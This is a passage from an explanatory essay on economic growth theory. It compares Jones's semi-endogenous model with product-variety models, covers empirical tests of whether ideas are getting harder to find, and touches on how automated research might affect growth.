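Growth also fades slowly when research stops growing. With the bracket reduced to −βg, growth of 1.28 per cent falls to half that rate after 25 years, a third after 50 and a quarter after 75, and never quite reaches zero. If β were exactly 1, the stock of ideas would rise by the same absolute amount every year, which Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls "arithmetic growth".

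### When the economy fails to settle

With steady research growth, Jones's equation cannot overshoot. Growth approaches r × m from one side and never crosses it. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, asked whether this still holds when time moves in steps and some knowledge becomes obsolete at each step. In the simplest version of their model, research depends only on the number of researchers, and

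next period's A = (1 − d) × A + constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where d is the share of knowledge that becomes obsolete in one period.

Suppose that the stock of knowledge is 10 per cent above its normal path. Some of the excess carries over to the next period, but researchers produce fewer new ideas than usual because the larger stock has made ideas harder to find. If q is the share of the stock that is new in a normal period, then for small deviations the excess one period later is 10 × (1 − βq) per cent.

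How the excess changes over time then depends on the product βq. If βq is below 1, the excess fades smoothly. If it is between 1 and 2, an excess in one period becomes a shortfall in the next, then a smaller excess, and the swings die out. If it is above 2, the swings grow, and the economy can end up alternating for ever between periods of high and low innovation.

Le Van and colleagues consider a case in which half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each period, the population grows by 10 per cent a period and λ is 0.4. The balanced path becomes unstable when β exceeds 3.96. (They write the exponent as 1 − β, so their threshold is −2.96.) At β = 4.5 their simulated economy repeats every two periods, and at β = 8 it can repeat every three. They prove that cycles of every length exist when β is above about 7.6, although an economy that starts near one of these cycles may not converge to it.

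Even if half of knowledge is lost each period, the American β of about 3 is inside the stable region. An excess of 10 per cent becomes a shortfall of about 6 per cent and then an excess of about 3 per cent. In Le Van and colleagues' baseline, where a period is one year and 2 per cent of knowledge becomes obsolete each year, their condition for a cycle requires a β of nearly 100. They call the cyclical cases a "theoretical stress test". The assumptions would be less strange if a period lasted a decade, since 10 per cent population growth is plausible over ten years. But researchers would then have to work for the whole decade with the knowledge they had at its start, and that delay makes the economy overshoot.

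The fuller version of their model, in which research also takes a share of output, can become unstable in the opposite way, when β is too low. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output goes to research, and if ideas hardly get harder to find, the process reinforces itself. With the baseline numbers, this happens when β is below about 0.06. If β is no higher than about 1 and there are diminishing returns elsewhere, Le Van and colleagues prove that the economy reaches its balanced path from any starting point. For higher β, they prove this only for economies that start close to the path, though a simulation with β at 1.2 also converged from far away.

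### Why subsidies change levels and not long-run growth

Suppose a government subsidises research so heavily that the share of the workforce doing research rises from 2 per cent to 4 and stays there. Research effort doubles once and then grows as before, so the economy follows the path in the table and technology ends up 25 per cent higher. Output per person ends up only about 22 per cent higher, because slightly fewer people are left to make goods. In Romer's model the same subsidy would permanently double the growth rate, and after a century output per person would be about three and a half times what it would have been without the subsidy.

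The government could raise the share again, but not indefinitely. If research grows by 4 per cent a year and the workforce by 1 per cent, research takes up a rising share of workers, and starting from 1 per cent it would employ all of them in a little over 150 years. Once the share stops rising, research can grow only as fast as the population. Writing n for population growth, the long-run growth rate is

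g = r × n

in which neither the subsidy nor the research share appears.

In simulations by Le Van and colleagues, permanently increasing the research share of savings from 20 to 35 per cent raised the growth of knowledge by up to 0.67 percentage points within ten years. Output growth fell by as much as 0.50 points, because less was left to invest in machines. Both growth rates then returned to their earlier levels. By contrast, increasing population growth from 2 to 3 per cent permanently raised output growth by 0.95 points. Because output growth rose by less than population growth, output per person, which shrinks slowly in their baseline, shrank a little faster. Output per person shrinks because they give labour a low weight in production. With the usual weight, faster population growth raises the growth of output per person.

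Jones acknowledged that his change removed what had seemed the main attraction of the new growth theories, that policy could change the long-run growth rate. But he thought the evidence supported him. American governments had changed taxes, schools, trade rules and research budgets many times since 1880, and none of these changes appears to have permanently altered the growth rate. He wrote that the invariance of long-run growth to policy "may be exactly what the data require". Policy can still have a large effect in his model, since doubling the research share eventually makes output per person 22 per cent higher and keeps it there.

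### Growth that depends on population

Many economists disliked the formula g = r × n. With r at 0.32, a population growing by 1 per cent a year supports growth of only about 0.3 per cent in the long run, and a constant population supports none. Jones credits the result to Edmund Phelps, who derived it in 1966, and William Nordhaus, who derived it in 1969 and called it a "peculiar result". Phelps was convinced by 1968, when he wrote that he would not want to go back and halve every past generation at random, because Mozart might have been among those lost.

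One objection is that countries with fast-growing populations have not generally had fast-growing incomes. Jones answers that ideas cross borders, so the formula applies to the combined population of all the countries whose researchers add to the shared stock of ideas, not to single countries.

The second objection is that a long-run rate of 0.3 per cent is far below the 2 per cent a year that the United States has averaged since 1870. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) argues that the country is far from its long-run path, because schooling and the share of people in research have both been rising. This makes the formula hard to test, since transitions last for decades and an economy can grow at several times its long-run rate for as long as anyone has kept good statistics.

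Jones doubts that a constant number of researchers could sustain growth by becoming ever more skilled, though this is possible in principle. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, twenty years of schooling make that person about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but this gain comes only once. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, skill grows exponentially, but only if people learn in exact proportion to the skill they already have. Jones points out that under this assumption, if your parents had twice as much education as mine, you would have to learn twice as much as I do in every hour of school.

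Critics have said the same about Jones's own model. Every model with steady exponential growth contains something that grows in exact proportion to itself. In Romer's model this is the stock of ideas, which requires β to be exactly 0, and in Jones's it is population. Jones replies that proportional growth is natural for living things in a way that it is not for knowledge, because cells divide and people have children. Some bacteria, for example, double every twenty minutes when they have enough food.

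The reply explains why a population can grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that the human population will, and the fall in birth rates that broke Kremer's loop suggests that it may not. In his second defence, Jones takes past population growth as a fact and works out what it implies for income. That works for the twentieth century, when the world's population did grow, but the model's long-run growth rate still depends on birth rates that the model does not explain.

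## From 1998: models in which new products absorb the extra researchers

Jones supposed that ideas get harder to find, which explained how research could rise fivefold without speeding up growth. In 1998 and 1999 Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt published models with a different explanation, keeping Romer's assumption that β is 0. In these models a larger economy develops more products. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same speed. Economists usually call these product-variety models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as "creative destruction".

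### Twenty ways to guide a piston rod

Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, who published a study of invention in merchant shipping in 1935. Gilfillan had noticed that inventors who face the same problem often solve it in quite different ways. For example, James Watt's steam engine used a linkage to guide its piston rod, and Gilfillan found 20 ways of doing the same thing in a 1901 book. In a bigger market, more of these rival solutions can be profitable. Customers benefit from the wider choice, but each solution needs its own researchers to keep improving.

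In Young's model a firm has to invest before it can sell anything, and the labour this takes rises exponentially with the quality it aims for:

labour invested per product = F × e^(μz)

Here z is the product's new quality divided by the best quality so far, and F and μ (mu) are constants. Raising z by 1 per cent raises the cost by μz per cent. It also raises sales by η − 1 per cent, where η (eta) measures how readily customers switch between products. New firms keep entering until each firm's earnings only just cover its investment, so a firm stops improving its product when the two percentages are equal. That gives

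z = (η − 1) / μ

which does not contain the size of the market. If the population doubles, the extra profits attract new firms until each one sells as much as before. The economy ends up with twice as many products, all improving at the old rate.

### Better products and more products

Most later work uses a simpler equation,

growth rate of A = δ × (R/Q)^λ

where A is now the average quality of a product and Q is the number of products. This is the idea production function with β at 0 and research effort spread over Q products. Output per person is proportional to Q^v × A, where v measures how much people gain from variety. In Young's model v is 1/(η − 1), or one third if η is 4. Therefore

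growth of output per person = v × (growth rate of Q) + (growth rate of A)

If the number of products, Q, is proportional to population, it grows at the population growth rate n, and the number of researchers per product, R/Q, changes only when the share of people doing research changes. The increase in products then adds v × n to growth, and improvements to products add an amount that depends on the research share.

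Suppose v is one third, λ is 1, population grows by 1 per cent a year and products improve by 1.5 per cent a year. Output per person then grows by about 1.8 per cent a year. If population stops growing, growth in output per person falls to 1.5 per cent and stays there, whereas in Jones's model it would fall towards zero. If instead the population doubles once, the number of products doubles and output per person ends up 26 per cent higher, with the growth rate unchanged. Doubling research in Jones's model with r at 0.32 gives almost the same gain. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objected to the phrase "growth without scale effects", which appeared in the titles of three of the papers he reviewed, because a larger population still raises the level of income per person in these models.

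In Jones's model, doubling the research share raises the level of income but not the long-run growth rate. In the product-variety example, it permanently doubles the improvement rate, from 1.5 to 3 per cent, so in most product-variety models policy can again change long-run growth. Young's model is an exception, because a subsidy that refunds a fixed share of every firm's research costs attracts more firms without making any of them improve its product faster. To raise growth, the government would have to subsidise bigger improvements at a higher rate.

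### Whether products keep exact pace with people

The result depends on Q rising in exact proportion to population. Jones tested this by letting Q = N^ψ, where N is population and ψ can take any value. If a constant share of people do research, research per product is then proportional to N^(1−ψ). He also let β exceed 0.

| β | ψ | What happens as population grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 1 | Constant growth, which depends on the research share |
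| 0 | below 1 | Research per product rises, so growth accelerates, as in Romer's model |
| 0 | above 1 | Research per product falls towards zero, leaving only growth from variety |
| above 0 | any value | Long-run growth is proportional to population growth, as in Jones's model |

So Romer's model needs one exponent to have an exact value, and the product-variety models need two. Jones thought only estimates of the exponents could settle which school was right.

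However, if ψ is close to 1 but not equal to it, the effect on growth would take a long time to show. If population grows by 1 per cent a year for a century and ψ is 0.9, the improvement rate in the example rises from 1.5 to about 1.7 per cent. If ψ is 1.1, it falls to about 1.4 per cent. A model that is slightly wrong about ψ could therefore fit a hundred years of data well. Jones's objection is much more damaging to the claim that growth can continue for ever without more people.

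Young accepted that an economy's size having exactly zero effect on its growth is a "knife-edge" case, but denied that it is an extreme one. More products can make customers less responsive to the quality of any one of them. Firms then have less reason to improve their products, and a larger economy grows more slowly. So zero lies in the middle of the possible range, but this does not explain why the real economy should be there.

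Peretto replied by changing the model so that it no longer needs exact parameter values. In *Robust endogenous growth*, Peretto (2018) lets output respond more than proportionally to the knowledge that drives growth, and still obtains constant growth for a "thick set" of parameter values. In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) extend this to responses that are less than proportional. Suppose that doubling firms' knowledge more than doubles output. Profits rise, new firms enter, and each firm's share of the market shrinks by enough to cancel its extra return, so income per person grows at a constant rate. If the response is less than proportional, entry changes in the opposite direction. Massari and Peretto estimated their growth equation on a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and found increasing returns to firms' knowledge, which suggests that the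 entry of new products has been restraining growth.

### Tests on research and productivity data

When research effort grows more slowly, Jones's model implies that the growth of ideas must eventually slow too, but in the product-variety models it need not, as long as society keeps devoting the same share of its resources to research.

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, compared these predictions with American data from 1950 to 2000. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the G5 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) grew by 4.7 per cent a year on average, but the growth rate fell by more than two-thirds over the period. American TFP growth averaged 1.4 per cent a year and had no trend. Research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of GDP from 1957. They concluded that steady growth needs research spending to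 be a steady share of GDP, not steady growth in the number of researchers, as the product-variety models predict.

On a straight-line trend, growth in the number of G5 researchers fell from about 8 per cent in 1950 to little more than 1 per cent in 2000. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and initial TFP growth of 1.4 per cent, Jones's equation then implies that TFP growth rises to about 1.9 per cent around 1970 and falls to 1.2 per cent by 2000. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, it peaks at 1.7 per cent and ends at 1.3 per cent. Actual TFP growth followed the reverse pattern, slowing between 1964 and 1975 and then picking up. This counts against Jones's model, but the predicted changes are much smaller than the ordinary year-to-year swings in productivity growth, and the data end during a productivity boom that faded a few years later.

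The other school's success depends on the measure of research. Ha and Howitt tried seven measures of research relative to the size of the economy, and five rose significantly. The share of American workers doing research roughly doubled on its trend line, so if λ is 1, product improvement should have doubled too. Research spending as a share of GDP fits much better, but Ha and Howitt acknowledged that its trend would also rise substantially without defence and space research.

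Ha and Howitt then used cointegration tests, which check whether two series that each drift over time stay tied together. Jones's model implies a tie between research effort and the level of technology, but they could not find one with any of three measures of research. Product-variety models imply that research and the size of the economy rise together one for one, and the tests supported this for all seven measures. When Ha and Howitt used both models to forecast productivity for years outside the estimation period, Jones's model kept predicting a slowdown that did not come. They warned that these results did not decisively refute his model, since the tests could have missed a real tie and fifty years may be too short a period.

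Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, compared the two theories using international data. The usual way to combine them is to regress TFP growth on both the research share and the growth rate of research effort. The research share should matter if the product-variety models are right, and the growth rate of research effort should matter if Jones's theory is right. Madsen's results over time favoured the product-variety models, but those models could not explain why productivity grew faster in some countries than in others. Saunoris (2011), in *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications*, also favoured the product-variety models, using American data from 1960 to 2007. Barcenilla-Visús and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2014, using data on ten manufacturing sectors in six rich countries.

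Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 such studies. Many supported the product-variety models, but he found at least one serious flaw in each of them. Several measured ideas by counting patents. The American stock of patents grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2014, which would imply that output per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but it actually grew by 1.6 per cent. Other studies filled gaps in the research data by interpolation, or used tests that can make a drifting research share look stable because they allow for too little delay. Herzer avoided these problems by using TFP and uninterpolated counts of researchers, for the United States and separately for 19 other rich countries, from 1980 to 2014. Both sets of results favoured Jones's school.

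Some of the studies in Herzer's review point to a mixture in which β is above 0 and ψ lies between 0 and 1, so that new products absorb only some of the extra researchers. Long-run growth of output per person is then

(v × ψ + r × (1 − ψ)) × n

which is again proportional to population growth. With v at one third, r at 0.32 and ψ at one half, a population growing by 1 per cent a year supports growth of about 0.33 per cent. A mixed answer about the past therefore leads to nearly the same long-run forecast as Jones's model. A decisive test would need the world's research effort to stop growing for several decades, which has not happened.

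Direct evidence on individual products also doesn't settle whether β is above 0. Bloom and colleagues showed that it takes ever more researchers to keep improving particular products. But Philippe Aghion and his co-authors replied in 2025 that entrepreneurs may drop a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start on a new one with more room for progress. Each product would then show falling returns even though the economy as a whole did not.

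### Unlimited output from fewer products

Trammell (2025), in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes a different problem, which he set out in full in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*. If spreading researchers over more products keeps growth from accelerating, then concentrating them on fewer products should accelerate it. Davidson had pointed out that in most versions of Peretto's 2018 model, growth would be hyperbolic if the range of products and total research stayed fixed. Trammell found the far stronger result that, in nearly all product-variety models, an economy that shrank its range of products fast enough could produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time.

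In the earlier example, v is one third, λ is 1, products improve by 1.5 per cent a year and the population is constant. The economy abandons most of its products and moves all its researchers to the rest.

| Cut in the number of products | Output per person just after the cut | New improvement rate (a year) | Time to regain the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | one half | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | one tenth | 1,500% | 8 weeks |
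| 1,000,000-fold | one hundredth | 1,500,000% | under 3 hours |

After t years output per person is proportional to

Q^v × e^(δ(R/Q)^λ × t)

As Q shrinks towards zero, the loss of variety reduces the first factor, but the second grows so much faster that the product of the two rises without limit, however small t is. If λ is below 1, Q must be cut further, but the conclusion still holds. This result assumes that people will accept a large enough quantity of old products in place of new ones. The models need that assumption, because otherwise an economy with a constant population and a fixed range of products would be much worse off for lacking new ones.

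No real economy could do this, because the number of products cannot fall below one and a pharmacologist cannot start designing aircraft engines overnight. But Trammell argues that even with such obstacles, cutting the range of products and subsidising research on those that remain would be enormously worthwhile. Any country, or even a single firm or philanthropic organisation, could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper that develops the same argument, calculates that permanently reducing product variety to early modern levels would, under standard assumptions, be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in income.

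Young's original model escapes because its research costs rise exponentially. In his model, quality after t periods depends on the logarithm of the labour invested per product:

output per person is proportional to Q^v × (ln(R/(F × Q)) / μ)^t

where R stands for all the labour that firms invest. A logarithm grows too slowly to outweigh the loss of variety, so for any period of time the best number of products is above zero. Suppose that a period in the model lasts 20 years, η is 4 and products improve by 2 per cent a year. Ten times as much labour per product would raise the rate to about 5 per cent, a thousand times to 8 per cent and a million times to 11 per cent. With λ = 1 and β = 0, ten times as much labour would already give 20 per cent.

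Young's economy is inefficient even when it avoids the infinite result. He showed that the market supplies too many products and improves them too slowly, because firms ignore the help that their research gives to later inventors. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, his formulas imply that the best plan has about one thirty-sixth as many products as the market, improving by 6 per cent a year. The 2026 working paper also calls such severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable". Such returns would nearly remove the puzzle even without new products, because if extra researchers hardly speed up a product's improvement, a growing research workforce would not accelerate growth much anyway.

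Trammell wrote in reply to a reader that Peretto's more robust models avoid the need for exact parameter values but make the problem of excess variety worse. In those models, output can respond more than proportionally to knowledge, and only the entry of new products keeps growth constant. Without that entry, growth would accelerate even with a fixed number of researchers.

### What the surviving versions imply for automated research

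Trammell wrote partly because forecasts of AI's effect on growth had relied almost entirely on Jones's kind of model, in which growth can become hyperbolic if machines do enough of the research and production. He thinks most of the fall in progress per researcher, but probably not all of it, comes from ideas getting harder to find. Many growth theorists believe the product-variety account, and if they are right, automation could have a weaker or stronger effect than in Jones's model.

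Full automation would raise growth less if each product has a speed limit, so that its efficiency can improve by at most some percentage a year however many researchers work on it. This is an extreme form of Young's assumption. Trammell finds it believable, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. If machines do all the work, including making more machines, their number grows exponentially even at a fixed level of efficiency. As efficiency rises, each machine helps to build new ones faster, so the growth rate itself rises. If efficiency improves at a limit of 3 per cent a year, and output is growing by 10 per cent a year when automation is complete, the growth rate rises to 10.3 per cent after a year, 20 per cent after 23 years and 40 per cent after 46. This double-exponential growth is the most that full automation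 can achieve under a speed limit.

The effect would be stronger if adding researchers to a product does speed up its improvement, and the economy has been wasting them by spreading them across too many products. Patents and trade secrets reward firms more for developing slightly different products than for improving a rival's design. Automated researchers that coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products could then produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter than people, built nothing, and were no more numerous than human researchers were generations ago.

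Trammell considers this much less plausible, because it means that the world has overlooked a vast and simple gain. A milder version is easier to accept. After a reader pointed him to a blog post by Hanson on the proliferation of products, Trammell agreed that the economy may well produce far too many trivially different ones, such as brands of pencils. Growth would speed up somewhat if researchers stopped duplicating one another's work on pencils, but how much depends on how quickly returns diminish as more of them work on the same product, and Young's model differs from the rest on this point.

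## 2020: measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

Tests on national statistics had not settled whether β is above 0, so Bloom and colleagues took a more direct approach. They measured how much research each further improvement took in things researchers have spent decades improving, such as computer chips, corn and medicines. They did the same for the American economy as a whole.

### Counting researchers and progress

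Their main measure is research productivity, the percentage progress per researcher in a year:

research productivity = growth rate of A / R

If 100 researchers improve a product by 2 per cent a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 2 per cent, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates R, the effective number of researchers, by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This converts laboratory equipment and other costs into an equivalent number of researchers and gives extra weight to researchers who earn more than the average graduate.

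For the whole economy, research spending is measured as investment in "intellectual property products", which the national accounts define as research, software and original works such as films. Progress is measured as TFP growth, averaged over each decade. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or about 4.3 per cent a year, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year. At that pace it halves every 13 or 14 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

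Other ways of counting researchers make little difference. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) reports that a simple headcount of American researchers follows almost the same curve. The number of researchers in rich countries rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015, and research productivity falls by as much or more with these broader counts.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

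Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which means chip density grows by 35 per cent a year. Chip makers kept up that pace from 1971 into the 2010s. Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of more than 35 companies and used patents to estimate the share that went into semiconductors. One version counts all the research spending of specialists such as Intel but only part of that of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Research effort rose 18-fold while density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

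For crops, the economists measured progress by the harvest per acre, smoothed because bad weather and pests can cut yields sharply in a single year. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on them grew much faster. Records of how companies divided their seed research among crops exist for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, so they estimated the missing years by drawing straight lines between the known figures.

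In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted new molecular entities, drugs that are not versions of existing ones. American regulators approved roughly as many a year in the 2000s as in the 1970s. Drug companies' research effort rose 9-fold from 1970, while the number of new drugs per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat, for an overall 5-fold fall by 2014. This test is lenient because it requires only a steady number of new drugs, not steady percentage growth in the stock of drugs. It also counts all drugs equally, although only two or three of each year's approvals become commercial successes. Bloom and colleagues therefore also compared falling death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications about them, and again found that research productivity had declined.

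Some of the decline in drug research productivity may come from duplicated work, which the idea production function represents with λ rather than β. In 2016 Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu suggested that pharmaceutical companies increasingly repeat one another's failed projects.

Of the 469 publicly listed firms with usable figures for three decades, only 12 per cent increased their research productivity, measured by sales growth, and another 4 per cent kept it roughly constant. These results are weaker evidence than the others, because companies tend to join the stock market while they are growing fast and slow down as they mature, whether or not ideas are getting harder to find.

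### From research productivity to β

If λ is 1, the idea production function makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so each 1 per cent rise in A lowers it by β per cent. Therefore

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of A

TFP grew by about 1.65 per cent a year on average, so β for the economy is 5.1 / 1.65, or 3.1. For chips it is 6.8 / 35, or 0.2. When λ is 1, r equals 1/β.

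| What improves | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| US agriculture (TFP) | 1970–2007 | −3.7 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Corn yield, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yield, adding crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2 | 4.5 | 0.22 |
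| Cotton yield, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Cotton yield, adding crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3 | −0.9 | none |
| Sales of listed firms | 3 decades | −11.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

When A grows at a constant rate, research productivity falls as fast as research effort rises, and β equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of output. This formula works for chips, but for the economy it gives 4.3 / 1.65, or 2.6. The remaining 0.5 of β comes from the slowdown in TFP growth.

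The crop estimates depend heavily on which research is counted. When research on pests and weeds is included, the β for corn falls by more than a third, and research productivity for cotton rises. The same problem affects every estimate for a single field. Corn breeders also use genetics and computing that others paid for, and chip makers use discoveries in optics and materials. If that outside research grew more slowly than spending on seeds or chips, the total research behind each product also grew more slowly than that spending, and the true β is lower than the estimate.

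### Why chips have the lowest β

Research productivity falls faster each year for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet the β for chips is about a fifteenth of the economy's. This is because β measures how much harder progress becomes each time the technology doubles, however long that takes.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research needed to keep up that pace doubled about four times. Each doubling of density therefore raised the research needed by only 14 per cent. TFP doubled less than twice between the 1930s and the 2000s, but the research needed for a given growth rate rose 41-fold, or about 8.6-fold for each doubling of TFP. Chips became much harder to improve because density rose so much in so short a time.

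If the r of 5 is right, doubling the number of chip researchers eventually makes chips 32 times as dense, whereas doubling all research raises TFP by only 25 per cent. These figures are in different units, though, and a chip with 32 times as many transistors is not 32 times as useful. If its usefulness doubled only when density rose 32-fold, r and β would both be 1 in units of usefulness. Bloom and colleagues also measured the TFP of semiconductor factories, which gives a β of 0.3 to 0.4, depending on the wage series. That is about double the β for density but still far below the economy's β.

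Industries probably differ a great deal in how hard ideas are to find. Jones suggests that ideas may be relatively easy to find in semiconductors and much harder in education and construction, which would help explain why some industries improve so much faster than others.

### Percentages or bushels

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. An OECD chapter on the dispute gives an example from farming. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from 100 bushels to 150. Percentage growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent a year, so by that measure ideas were getting harder to find, even though the yearly gain in bushels did not shrink.

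These figures give a β of exactly 1, because yields rose by half and percentage growth fell by a third. Whether ideas are getting harder to find then depends on whether the dividing line is β = 0 or β = 1. The choice matters for chips and listed firms, whose β is either below 1 or close to it. It doesn't change the conclusion for the economy as a whole, because TFP rose about 3.3-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the absolute increase in TFP per researcher still fell about 12-fold.

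The choice of measure also does not change the long-run forecast. An economist who prefers to count in bushels can accept the value of β and still expect growth to fade if research effort stops rising.

The bushel example also conflicts with the table, where the β for corn is 4.5 or 7.2. The OECD's version compares yields with all agricultural research, which hardly grew, while Bloom and colleagues used research on corn, which grew rapidly.

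### What a different λ changes

The estimates in the table assume that λ is 1. If researchers duplicate one another's work, some of the fall in research productivity comes from crowding, and β must be smaller. On a balanced growth path ideas grow at the rate g = r × m, where m is the growth rate of research, so

β = λ × m / g

r = λ / β = g / m

The unknown λ cancels out of r. This is why economists can say more about r than about β.

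| λ | β for chips | r for chips | β for the economy | r for the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

For chips, r is the same to the last digit for every λ because density grew at a steady rate. The economy's r falls slightly because TFP growth slowed. If TFP growth had held steady at 1.65 per cent, r would be 0.38 for every λ. Using the simple formula for an economy that is not on its balanced growth path therefore introduces an error that is small by the standards of the subject.

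Estimating λ is difficult because research effort and technology have both risen fairly smoothly for decades. This makes it hard to tell from a regression whether growth failed to speed up because researchers got in each other's way or because the remaining ideas were harder. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, also notes that good data on inputs and outputs are often scarce and that the assumed equation may be wrong, so the resulting estimates can be "highly uncertain or unreliable".

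The clearest evidence about λ would come from a sudden change in research effort, since λ determines how far growth jumps at first.

The value of r depends heavily on the growth of research effort, though not on λ. Jones is unsure, for example, how much of the growth in German, Japanese and Chinese research to include. If research effort actually grew by 3 per cent a year instead of 4.3, the simple formula would give an r of 0.55 instead of 0.38.

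### Less able researchers

Research employs a much larger share of workers than it did in the 1930s. If the most talented people became researchers first, later recruits were on average less able, and progress per researcher would have fallen even if ideas had not become harder to find. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu made this argument in 2024, and in their account the decline ends once research's share of the workforce stops growing.

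Dividing research spending by a wage corrects for part of this, because a less able researcher usually earns less and so adds less than one full researcher to R. But the average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college. To allow for that, Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming that the pay of an equally able graduate rose 1 percentage point a year faster than the recorded average. This lowers the economy's β from 3.1 to 2.5 and raises its r to 0.4, while the β for chips stays at 0.2. Dividing by GDP per person instead of graduate pay has a similar effect, with a β of 2.6 for the economy.

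For falling talent to explain the whole decline, the ability of the average graduate would have to have fallen by 5.1 per cent a year, or 41-fold since the 1930s. Falling talent can therefore account for only part of the measured β. If ability fell by 2 per cent a year, β would be about 1.9 and r about 0.53, and in the long run a given growth in research would support two thirds more growth in technology.

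The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge grows, inventors make their first invention later in life and work in larger teams. People have to learn more before they can add anything. This is one way a larger stock of ideas makes the next idea harder to find, so it helps explain why β is above 0.

### More patents per dollar

Bloom and his co-authors compared research directly with growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They measured ideas by patents, which they matched to census records of all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the same puzzle, with research spending roughly tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

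Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but fell among firms listed on the stock market. Listed firms' share of American patents fell from 63 to 55 per cent. The share held by manufacturers, which earlier studies often focused on, fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to about 30 per cent in the 2010s.

Patent counts can rise without more ideas if patents have become easier to get, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet in the 1990s and then fell. The same increase in research spending also came with a larger increase in patents over time. A firm that spent 10 per cent more on research obtained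 about 2.5 per cent more patents in the late 1970s, and about 4.6 per cent more by the 2010s.

The second step, from patents to sales per worker, had not weakened either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the period and 3.7 points faster at the end. The part of growth not explained by firms' own patents fell after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. Companies with more than 10,000 employees may be keeping rivals from using their discoveries. These companies produced about 70 per cent of breakthroughs in the 1970s, 59 per cent in the 1990s and about 70 per cent again by the 2010s.

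This evidence weakens the case for a positive β less than the title suggests. Patents per dollar measure the absolute number of new ideas, like the bushel measure. Suppose each patent is one idea, λ is 1, and patents per researcher are rising. Then β is below 1 but could still be above 0. A β of 0 would require the growth rate of the patent stock to triple along with research spending. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate has risen, with large swings, and acknowledge that more patents a year do not guarantee faster growth of the stock.

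Fort and colleagues' most direct test also gave mixed results. They checked whether firms obtained fewer patents over time for the same research input, using 18 combinations of patent and research measures. Patents per unit of research input fell clearly in only two combinations, but one of those was the simplest, patents granted relative to research spending. Patents also cover only some ideas, and they note that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find.

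A stands for productivity in the idea production function, so research productivity falls whether researchers find fewer ideas or each idea adds less to output. In either case, an r of about a third describes what American research achieved. The cause does affect whether r will stay at that level. A change in policy could raise r if dominant firms or regulations stop ideas from spreading, but not if the easiest discoveries have already been made.

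Fort and colleagues also object to the method itself. Because researchers can choose a new β for each industry and period, the equation always fits the data perfectly. A stricter test would take β from one period and use it to predict the next. Another possibility they mention is that researchers and their equipment are complements, as Jakub Growiec and co-authors proposed in 2022. Progress per researcher could then fall because laboratories had too little new equipment.

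### Products that firms abandon

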